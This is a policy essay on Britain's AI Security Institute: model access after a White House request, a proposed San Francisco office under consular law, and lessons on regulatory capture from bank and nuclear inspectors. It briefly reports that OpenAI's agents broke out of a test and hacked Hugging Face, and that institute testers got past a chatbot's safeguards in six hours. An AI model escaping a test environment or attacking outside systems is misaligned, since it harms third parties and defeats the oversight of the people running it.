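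The two authors warn against overstretching the technical staff, and admit that helping to build an industry would take the institute beyond its present remit. Other countries and companies use the institute's methods partly because its staff have tried them on the best models. If they could not do this for a year or two, their software and advice would gradually become less useful. The proposals would make a short loss of access easier to manage, but would not fully replace access.

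### Calls for legislation

Some MPs wanted stronger rules before the White House request became public. In May, an MP asked in the Commons whether voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient, according to a Westminster Brief transcript. The minister answered that Britain already regulated AI at the point of use, and that a new law let ministers bring chatbots under existing rules. Chi Onwurah asked Narayan much the same question in the letter from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 4 September, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 23 October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in Parliament's magazine, The House, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

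A British law would help most where a company is unwilling to share a model and wants to sell it in Britain. Neither condition clearly held for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain, so threatening to keep it off the British market would have had little effect. If the White House had turned its request into an order, Anthropic would have had to break either American or British law, and it would probably have obeyed the United States, where it has its headquarters. A law could still discourage informal requests, because the company could reply that it had a legal duty to let the British test the model.

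Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called instead for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote on 9 September, so he was responding to warnings from Anthropic's researchers, not to the White House request. A treaty still fits the problem better than the other proposals, because it could bind the American government as well as the companies. But that government would have to sign it, and Trump was dismissing worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" in the same week that Politico published its report.

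### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that they believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". The institute published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request. Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The directors also saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

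If they are right, testing a model shortly before its release may be too late. A company could use a new model internally for months to help design the next one, and might never release it. To judge that risk, the institute would need to know what happens inside the companies between launches. Engineers in California know much of this, so the letter gives supporters of a San Francisco office a better argument than they had in 2024. But the White House could also ask companies not to discuss models they are still developing, just as it asked them to withhold finished ones.

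Burnham responded by putting AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that would, among other things, let independent experts check how developers manage the risks. According to 10 Downing Street, the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the United States signed such a compact, it would find it harder to justify keeping models from British testers. Trump had already rejected international guardrails, the Associated Press noted.

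## What a government office abroad may do, and how others have used the Bay Area

To open the institute's San Francisco office, Britain needed the consent of the US government, which later asked developers to withhold models from the institute. The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty that both countries have joined. A consulate is a government's office in a foreign city, usually under an embassy in the capital. The treaty requires the host government to agree to a consulate and its location, and lets it reject any staff member later without giving a reason.

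The State Department oversees how foreign government offices of every kind open, operate and close, according to the U.S. State Department's *Office of Foreign Missions/Houston Regional Office (OFM/Houston) Fact Sheet* (2024). The Foreign Missions Act generally requires a foreign government to notify the department before leasing an office and then wait up to 60 days. Donelan's timetable allowed three or four months in total, so a full wait would have used up much of it. No British request for consent has come to light, but there may well have been one, since governments usually handle such requests privately.

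### Inside the consulate or outside it

Britain already had a consulate in San Francisco. It could have put the institute's team there or rented a separate office, which the State Department would probably have classed as a "miscellaneous foreign government office". In early 2024, the eight states covered by the department's Houston branch had 28 of these offices, with about 176 people in total, so an office of half a dozen people would not have been unusual. In either case, US federal regulations would have required Britain to tell the State Department who worked there.

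The treaty's list of consular functions includes developing scientific relations and learning, by lawful means, about the host country's economic and scientific life. Meeting OpenAI's engineers and reporting to London clearly fit. Testing an unreleased model is less obviously consular work. Consulates may also take on other tasks if the host country's laws allow them and its government does not object, so the institute would have been wise to ask the US government first.

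Papers would have been better protected in the consulate than in a separate office. American police may not enter the consulate's working areas without permission, though they can assume permission in an emergency such as a fire. The authorities may not search or seize its archives wherever they are, so a consular laptop in a taxi should have the same legal protection as a file in the consul's safe. The treaty also obliges the host country to take all appropriate steps to protect a consulate's premises against intruders, though that would be little help against hackers. A separate office gets none of these protections from the treaty. Its protection would depend on general American law about foreign states and on anything the two governments agreed.

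### Staff and the American courts

*Diplomatic and Consular Immunity*, the US State Department's guide for police and courts, divides staff into categories with different privileges. Under the treaty, an American court normally can't try a British civil servant at the consulate for official acts. An American hired locally by the consulate has only the protection the US government chooses to give, which is usually none.

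This could have mattered to the developers. Suppose someone sues OpenAI over harm from a model that the institute tested before release. The court could not force the consulate to hand over its test report, or a British official there to testify about the test, but it might be able to question the American engineer who ran it. Britain could object, because the treaty requires the host not to hinder a consulate's work unduly. Even so, OpenAI's lawyers would probably consider this risk before agreeing to share the model. The institute seems to have planned to hire most of the team locally, so most of the testers could have been open to such questioning.

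A tester who flew in from London for a week might have had no immunity either. According to an Oakland Police Department order (2000), people on short-term official duty with diplomatic missions ordinarily have none. The order is old and the passage is about embassies, so it is only a rough guide to how California would treat such a visitor today. Visitors can, however, leave most of their papers at home.

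### No right to inspect

British staff in California would have had no special right to enter Anthropic's building. Consular staff must obey local law, and the treaty does not let them demand information from a company.

A British law on access to models would not have changed this, because a country may not enforce its laws in another country without that country's permission. Parliament could let a regulator fine a company's British branch for refusing to share a model, but officials could impose that fine from London. Supporters of legislation therefore have no particular reason to want an office in San Francisco, and the office would not have been a substitute for a law.

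The host government can limit whom foreign officials meet. A flyer from the U.S. State Department (2024) describes a requirement on Chinese officials' meetings and visits, which the department imposed in response to China's restrictions on American diplomats. Britain is a close ally and has no comparable restrictions, so the department would be unlikely to apply the same rule to the institute. But even a mild version would have hampered an office whose main purpose was meeting people.

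### The offices compared

Denmark, the European Union and Britain have all had officials in the Bay Area whose job was to deal with technology companies. The US institute also has an office there, but it is part of the host government, so it needs no foreign consent.

| Office | Start | Main work | Does it test models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish technology ambassador, Palo Alto | 2017 | Talks with companies, trade, security policy | No sign of it |
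| EU office, San Francisco | September 2022 | Explaining EU law, reporting to Brussels, arranging visits | No sign of it |
| British consulate and technology envoy, San Francisco | Envoy appointed in 2020 | Trade, investment, contacts with companies | No sign of it |
| US institute's second office, San Francisco | By June 2024 | Testing, research, partnerships with developers | Yes |

The first three do diplomatic work, which means meeting people, reporting home and explaining their governments' policies. The US institute does the technical work, such as running tests and handling confidential results. The British plan would have put a foreign government's testers in the area, which none of these diplomatic posts seems to have done. But dozens of countries have consulates in and around San Francisco, and one of them may have technical staff there, so the plan may not have been unique.

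### Denmark's technology ambassador

Denmark sent the diplomat Casper Klynge to Silicon Valley in 2017 as the world's first national technology ambassador. In an interview, he argued that the biggest companies there had more global influence than many countries. He said Denmark wanted direct relations with them and wanted to understand how fast-changing technology would affect the country. The interview appeared in Fortune as *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017) and in Business Insider as *The world's first national technology ambassador is heading to Silicon Valley*.

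A researcher writing for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy learned in Palo Alto that Denmark's diplomats had started out in the office of the Danish Chamber of Commerce. Five years later, the EU's office started out sharing space with the Irish consulate. Britain could presumably have found a few desks in its own consulate, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain why the institute missed its summer deadline. Money, recruitment or ministers' approval are more likely reasons.

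Klynge had two conflicting jobs. He was trying to attract investment from technology companies and promote Danish exports, according to Diplomatic Courier's *The Rise of the Tech Ambassador*. He also wanted the companies to take more responsibility for their effects on society, but he had no power to make them do it. He admitted in Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018) that there was "still a lot of work to do".

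In 2020 Denmark's foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, called for a relaunch and a more "goal-orientated" effort, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (2020). This suggests that three years of contacts had not produced enough results to satisfy the government. However, Kofod became foreign minister after the tech ambassador post began, and new ministers often relaunch existing programmes.

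Denmark did then publish results. According to *Security*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, the security goals the country met for 2021 to 2023 include hosting a high-level NATO visit to Silicon Valley, bringing together at least 20 countries for talks with the industry, and helping Danish authorities talk to the five social media platforms most popular with children. Almost all of these are meetings, which show that a small country with an office in Palo Alto can get companies to meet, but not that any company changed a product as a result. The institute would have needed a more demanding measure, such as extra days of access to a model.

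Klynge's successor, Anne Marie Engtoft, later moved the ambassador's post to Copenhagen. *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, explains that technology had become a matter for European and security policy far beyond California, and that relations with the companies were mature enough for the team in Silicon Valley to handle the daily work. Denmark kept that team but judged its most senior person more useful at home. The British plan instead put a research director in San Francisco, with no obvious date for bringing the post back.

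### The EU's office

The EU's office works under its embassy-like delegation in Washington and coordinates with Brussels, according to *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022), a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The office's first head, Gerard de Graaf, had been responsible for two major laws on digital companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Digital Watch's *New EU Office to open in San Francisco* reported that the office was meant to make relations with digital companies less confrontational.

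De Graaf could not enforce either law from San Francisco, but the European Commission in Brussels could. A company that misunderstood the rules risked a large fine, so it had good reason to listen to him. The institute's staff would have had no colleagues in the UK who could enforce such rules. They could have offered expert testing and a chance to fix problems before launch, which would appeal only to a company that wanted help.

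Most of the EU office's published activities are talks and visits. In May 2026 it hosted the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, who met about 100 European founders, investors and other professionals at a town hall, according to EEAS. In November 2025, more than 1,000 people came to a European film festival that the office organised with consulates and cultural institutes. These attendance figures give little indication of what EU officials learned from the companies.

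The EU's San Francisco office has also dealt with AI safety. EEAS's *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024) lists an event on international AI governance and safety on 22 November 2024, the last scheduled day of the institute's own conference in the Bay Area. The date was probably chosen because many of the relevant people were in town that week. But the EU has kept its AI Office in Brussels, and the San Francisco office does not list model testing among its activities. The EU evidently didn't see having premises in the city as enough reason to put testers there.

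### Britain's consulate

Britain appointed the entrepreneur Joe White as its first technology envoy to the United States in 2020. He was also consul general in San Francisco, so when Donelan announced the institute's office, Britain already had a channel for introductions to companies, investors and universities.

The institute's office would have had to offer more than that. A consul can arrange a meeting with Anthropic's head of policy, but is unlikely to know whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the ability or because the test software was faulty. It would have been useful to have someone on hand who could tell. One or two technical staff at the consulate could have done this without a new branch, although they could not have run many tests on their own.

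### The American testers in San Francisco

The US institute still had its San Francisco office in late 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, lists the institute's locations as Washington and downtown San Francisco and says work is normally in person. The name has an extra S because Trump had ordered government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains.

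NIST's San Francisco office probably has testers. In December 2025, NIST advertised for an AI research scientist, based in San Francisco or a second city, whose duties included improving red teaming and other tests. An older advert, *Supervisory Management and Program Analyst*, sought someone in San Francisco to manage partnerships, including with companies. So the Americans wanted both technical staff and relationship managers in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives some support to the British idea of having an office there. Neither advert shows how much being there improved access.

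Even the US government's testers need the companies' consent. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* and the 2026 careers page both describe the companies' participation as voluntary. An American official can rely on Washington's influence over an American company, but the office gives that official no right of access to a model.

The advertised salary for the research scientist post was $120,579 to $195,200, or roughly £90,000 to £146,000 at the exchange rate in the earlier cost calculation. That is almost the same as Levels 4 to 7 of the institute's London scale. If the Americans could fill their San Francisco posts at those salaries, the institute might not have needed the $300,000 assumed in the middle case. But patriotism may have helped the Americans recruit, and it is unclear how many of the posts they filled.

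The US institute employs only American citizens. Many AI researchers in the Bay Area are foreigners, and a British office could have recruited some of them, if their immigration status allowed it, without competing with its US partner. But they would have been the first to lose access under a ban on foreign nationals like the one of June 2026.

### Gains and costs of being abroad

Being abroad helps most with information that people do not write down, such as a change to a launch date. Reporting on technology is part of the EU office's job, but neither it nor the Danes seem to have published a case in which being in the Bay Area gave them an early warning. Such cases may exist but be confidential, and their value is still hard to estimate.

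Meetings are easier to arrange locally, and the Danish results suggest that the companies do attend. But a company can agree to meetings readily because they require so little of it. Letting testers use an unreleased model for three weeks is a much bigger favour, and there is no evidence from the diplomatic posts that meetings lead to that kind of access.

The main drawback is dependence on the host government. In a dispute over models, Washington could have refused to accept a replacement for a departing British tester, without taking any action against the companies. Britain might also have complained less about the White House request in 2026 if it had had an office and staff to lose, though this is speculation.

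Distance from ministers is also a disadvantage. A research director in California would have missed the short conversations in London where officials decide what to test next and how worried to be. Because of the time difference, a real emergency would have meant waking the minister, and more ambiguous findings would have waited until the next day. Denmark's decision to bring its ambassador home suggests that distance is a bigger problem for senior staff than for the people who deal with companies every day.

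The institute could have protected its most sensitive material by keeping it on computers in London. The San Francisco team would then have worked on most tests over a network and kept few papers in the office, which would have reduced the risk of theft.

The best-protected staff would have been British officials posted from London, who could have had both security clearance and consular immunity. But the office was supposed to attract people already living in California, most of whom would have had neither. As a compromise, Britain could have posted one or two cleared testers to the consulate and hired a few local researchers to work on software and safeguards. With American agreement, it could have started within weeks in borrowed rooms, though a team that small would have recruited very few of the senior people ministers wanted.

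## Closeness to industry: evidence from inspectors and supervisors

British testers in San Francisco would have lived among the people whose products they tested. Their children might have gone to the same schools, and the testers might later have taken jobs at nearby AI companies. Governments have long placed bank examiners, financial regulators and nuclear inspectors near the firms they oversee, and economists have measured some of the effects. None of that research is about AI, so it is only a rough guide to how a San Francisco office would have affected the institute's judgement.

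### How closeness could help or harm

The argument for closeness is that an examiner who frequently visits a company learns things its official reports leave out, such as which manager cuts corners. Economists call this soft information. With it, the examiner knows where to look and finds more problems, and a company that expects this takes fewer risks. At the institute, a remark from an engineer might lead to a new test, and the test to a repair before launch, but only if the tester acts on the remark.

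The argument against closeness is that it can give testers reasons to go easy on a company. They may hope to work there, need its goodwill to do their job at all, or have made friends there. If this leniency goes far enough, the public body ends up serving the industry it examines instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture.

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor James Kwak (2014), describes two ways this can happen. In the traditional account, officials act out of material interest: they may take bribes, depend on the industry for their agency's budget, or want a better-paid industry job through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it examines. Kwak adds "cultural capture", in which officials come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they are serving the public, though they may gain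 nothing themselves.

Kwak gives three reasons why this happens: people tend to agree with those they see as part of their own group, those they look up to and those they know socially. In one experiment he cites, players offered more money to "stars" who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect chosen the stars at random. A laboratory game is very different from a decision about a bank, but Kwak also gives an example from real supervision. In 2010, staff setting up a new American consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the agency that supervised the bank, thinking this person was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

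Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak conceded in a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes for anyone to isolate the effect of cultural capture. A critic can therefore allege it whenever a regulator agrees with a company, and the regulator can always reply that the company was right.

The need for continued access doesn't fit neatly into either category. A tester who doesn't want to work for OpenAI, and doesn't greatly admire it, might still soften a report so that colleagues can test the next model. The tester would be acting in the institute's interest, and perhaps even the public's, since a harsh report about one model could prevent the institute from examining a more dangerous one.

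### Banks whose supervisors moved away

The best evidence for being close to industry comes from American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, makes its rules in Washington and supervises banks from more than 60 field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) used the agency's old telephone directories to work out when field offices opened and closed over about 30 years. When an office closed, a more distant one took over its banks. The paper compared those banks with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time.

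The banks that lost their local office became riskier. Their ratio of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) to total assets fell by 3.7% compared with the other banks, equivalent to a drop from 10% to about 9.6%. The ratio fell because the banks paid more to shareholders, not because they lost money. Their dividends rose by 10% more than those of the other banks, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017).

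More of these banks also failed, mostly two to three years later. The increase was 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points per quarter, or about one extra failure for every 125 to 210 banks over four years. The 0.03 estimate comes from the stricter comparison and is only marginally statistically significant. The researchers found no clear change in bad loans or formal enforcement actions.

The OCC probably wasn't just closing offices where banks were about to get into trouble. It usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no such change. When an office opened, the banks near it became safer by a similar amount. The effect also held throughout the period, so email and better computers had not made distance irrelevant.

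*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, studied office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013 and found similar results. It looked at small community banks, where examiners visit rather than work permanently. After a closure, the affected banks lent 6–10% more than other banks in the same county, especially in riskier areas such as commercial property. They also had larger losses and more failures in the crisis of 2008–09. The further away the new office was, the more risk the banks took.

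Lim and colleagues tested the two arguments against each other. If nearby supervisors had mostly been captured, banks should have become safer when the supervisors moved away, but they became riskier. This means that better information outweighed capture on average, though some capture may still have occurred. One of the 2017 results may be a sign of it, since banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted less when it closed. Gopalan and colleagues take this as evidence that the loss of relationships did not cause the extra risk. Alternatively, examiners who had known a bank for many years may no longer have been restraining it much, so the bank had less to gain when they left.

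Closing an office can also do harm by driving out staff. Lim and colleagues cite research by Kandrac and Schlusche on a regulator that moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of the examiners quit, and the savings banks they had supervised became riskier. The Californian recruits whom ministers wanted in 2024 were presumably also reluctant to move to London.

### Companies near the financial regulator

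Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal asked whether companies near an office of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, keep more honest accounts. In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (2011), they studied 331 companies that corrected their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002 after overstating their profits, and about 11,400 that made no corrections. They measured the distance from each company's home county to the SEC's headquarters or the nearest of its five regional offices.

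Counties more than 100 kilometres away were three and a half times more likely to have a company announce such a correction. This study is weaker than the ones about banks because the SEC's offices hardly moved, so the researchers could not compare the same company before and after a move. Counties near Washington or New York also differ from remote ones in many ways, though the researchers tried to control for some of them.

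The researchers could also count only the misreporting that companies admitted, so a lenient local office might have lowered the count by not asking for corrections. But among the companies that did correct their accounts, the SEC was more likely to investigate those close to its offices, which is the opposite of what a lenient office would do.

The researchers suggest that companies near an SEC office learn from casual conversation what the regulator is looking for, and sometimes hire accountants and lawyers who used to work there. The revolving door may even help here, because former officials can warn a company before it breaks the rules. At the institute, such conversation could do damage by giving away the secret test questions.

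### Examiners who take turns

State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks. The law fixes the rotation at 12 or 18 months, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner when it is in trouble. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank. The sample covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, which reported on an earlier version of the study.

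Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners often raised it again. The gap was largest in the rating of the bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, so the leniency seems to have delayed banks in fixing their problems.

The state examiners were more lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy, and local unemployment explained more of the difference than any other factor the researchers tested. A lack of money and skilled staff mattered too. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs in banking. In the 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues listed industry capture as a partial explanation, but in the 2013 abstract they named concern for the local economy and differences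 in resources instead.

These results suggest that pressure on the institute is more likely to come from London than from San Francisco. British testers in San Francisco would have had no reason to protect jobs in California. But British ministers want developers to build data centres and open offices in Britain, so they have a local economy to protect, and they employ the testers wherever the testers live.

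The study also gives a reason to have two bodies test the same model. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was stricter before the rotation began in the 1990s, when state and federal examiners both oversaw the bank in every period. If the British and American institutes get different results, someone can ask why, but leniency by a single tester is hard to spot. Joint tests like those of late 2024 are therefore probably a better safeguard than having the institutes take turns.

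### The New York Fed

The strongest warning about closeness comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest banks in the world. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why its supervision had failed. Dudley gave Beim unlimited access on the understanding that the results would stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

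Beim interviewed dozens of employees for his 2009 report and concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture, which had become too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often made them water down their findings to fit an agreed view.

Beim had no comparison group, so he could not show that supervisors further away would have done better. Part of the problem he found also had little to do with distance, because in any city an examiner with good information can have a boss who does not want to hear it. The institute's choice of who approves a report therefore matters at least as much as where its testers work.

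His findings are compatible with the studies of office closures because the banks were so different. Lim and colleagues studied small banks that examiners visited, which have little glamour and often need advice. The largest banks usually have examiners working inside the building, among people who earn far more than they do. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the largest banks, and there are so few such developers that a tester who fell out with one would lose a large share of the interesting work. The favourable results from small banks therefore probably overstate what a San Francisco office would have gained.

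### How nuclear inspectors live with the industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put inspectors even closer to the industry. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. They work there every day, watch repairs and safety tests, read the operators' logs and walk through the control room. Specialists from the commission's regional offices come in for subjects that need more expertise.

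Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give these inspectors a rent-free office and the same access as regular employees. The owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

Other rules are meant to keep the inspectors independent. They can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. They, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in nuclear companies that the commission lists. They report to the commission's regional office, whose managers visit the plant to check their work. Inspectors are also supposed to avoid close friendships with the plant's employees, which is probably hard in a small town where the plant is the main employer.

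The institute could have copied several of these rules in San Francisco without any new law. It could have banned its testers from holding shares in developers, or in funds that had invested in them. It could have had a manager in London review the team's findings and send a different tester to repeat some of the work. It could also easily have set a fixed length for San Francisco postings, since it already hires many specialists for only 24 months.

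But such short appointments create a problem that the nuclear rules were not designed for. An inspector whose tour ends can move to another plant and keep the same employer. A tester in San Francisco would have needed a new job when the appointment ended, and the obvious employers would have been the companies whose models they had just tested. The institute could have made its testers wait a year before joining one of those companies, but some of the people it wanted would then have turned the job down. A longer contract, with a promise of work elsewhere in the institute afterwards, might have protected testers' independence better.

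The comparison does not extend to legal power. A nuclear plant cannot run without the commission's licence, and its owner cannot remove a resident inspector for being difficult.

### What changes without legal powers

Supervisors in all these cases could act on what they learned. Bank examiners can lower a bank's rating or make it hold more capital, and the SEC can take a company to court. The institute can only tell a developer what it has found and hope the developer fixes it. Part of the benefit in the older studies came from the fear of punishment, and an office in San Francisco would not have given the institute the power to punish developers.

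The evidence about advice is the most applicable to the San Francisco office, because giving advice doesn't require legal powers. Lim and colleagues found that banks earned less for the risk they took after their local supervisory office closed, and they think one reason is that the banks had lost a source of expert advice. Xander Davies, the red team leader, told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

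Kwak quotes Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator and saw a symptom of capture in supervisors who did their "problem solving with" a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules. Solving problems with the company is also the institute's whole method, because it has no rules to enforce. An outsider who sees a friendly relationship between the two therefore can't tell whether the institute is doing its job well or has been captured.

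The institute's lack of powers also makes it riskier to offend a company. A bank has to open its books next year even if it dislikes its examiner, but a developer that dislikes a report can give the institute three days with the next model instead of three weeks and blame a tight schedule. The testers know this when they write the report. Friendly contact in San Francisco might have made a developer more tolerant of bad news, but it would also have given the institute more to lose by delivering it.

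### Signs of independence and dependence

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to the New York Times article. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A body thoroughly captured by industry would be unlikely to look so hard for weaknesses, or to let a newspaper observe the work.

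But finding faults in every model is easier on the companies than finding that one is much worse than the others, because a problem they all share doesn't embarrass any one of them. The article also notes that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Much of that secrecy is sensible, since nobody should publish a working way to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. But outsiders still can't compare what the testers found with what they published, so they can't check whether the findings were softened.

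The financial evidence is also mixed. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, which removed the most obvious financial motive for favouring the company. Staff who gave up far better pay at AI companies are probably hard to influence with money too, though some may want that pay later. Figures on how many staff leave for AI developers would be the simplest check on the revolving door, but those figures are missing.

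Cultural capture is harder to rule out. The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him how fast their technology was advancing. Some of the institute's staff used to work for those companies. If they share a blind spot with their former colleagues, it probably concerns which dangers deserve attention rather than whether danger exists. A tester could be very strict about biological weapons and still neglect a problem that nobody at the companies talks about.

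Kwak also gives a reason for optimism by contrasting bank regulators, few of whom joined to protect consumers, with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already care about the environment. The institute is probably more like the environmental agency, because people join it to reduce the risks of AI. Working in San Francisco would have tested that commitment more than working in London does, because a team of six or ten would have been far outnumbered by developers' employees, many of them richer and better known in the field.

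The institute could make its independence easier to judge by publishing how many serious problems it reported to each company before launch, and how many the company had fixed by the launch date. These figures would not reveal how to exploit the problems. A company might refuse the institute access because of them, but that refusal would also be informative.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the two San Francisco developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered to embed evaluators from outside organisations, which would place them much closer to the companies than an office across town. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

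It is unclear whether either company has put its pledge into practice. A working scheme would need named evaluators, a start date and published terms, and none of these has become public. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement. They also do not guarantee the institute a role, since the companies could choose a private organisation instead.

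If the companies keep their word, an embedded evaluator could learn things that an institute employee elsewhere in the city would hear about secondhand or not at all. The evaluator could see how the company uses a new model internally, months before any launch. Seeing this matters more if the institute's directors were right in their November letter.

An evaluator inside the company's building would also face the same pressures that Beim described at the New York Fed, but without a bank examiner's legal powers. The nuclear rules suggest looking for terms that give the evaluator the same access as an employee, limit how long one person stays, bar the evaluator from owning shares in the company, and require a boss based elsewhere. The most important term would be the right to publish findings that the company dislikes.

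Rotating evaluators between AI developers would be harder than rotating inspectors between nuclear plants, because the developers compete. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI after two years would bring knowledge of Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic would object. The evaluators' employer could instead move them between an embedded post and its own office. For British staff that office could be in London, although the US government might still object to foreigners working inside the companies.
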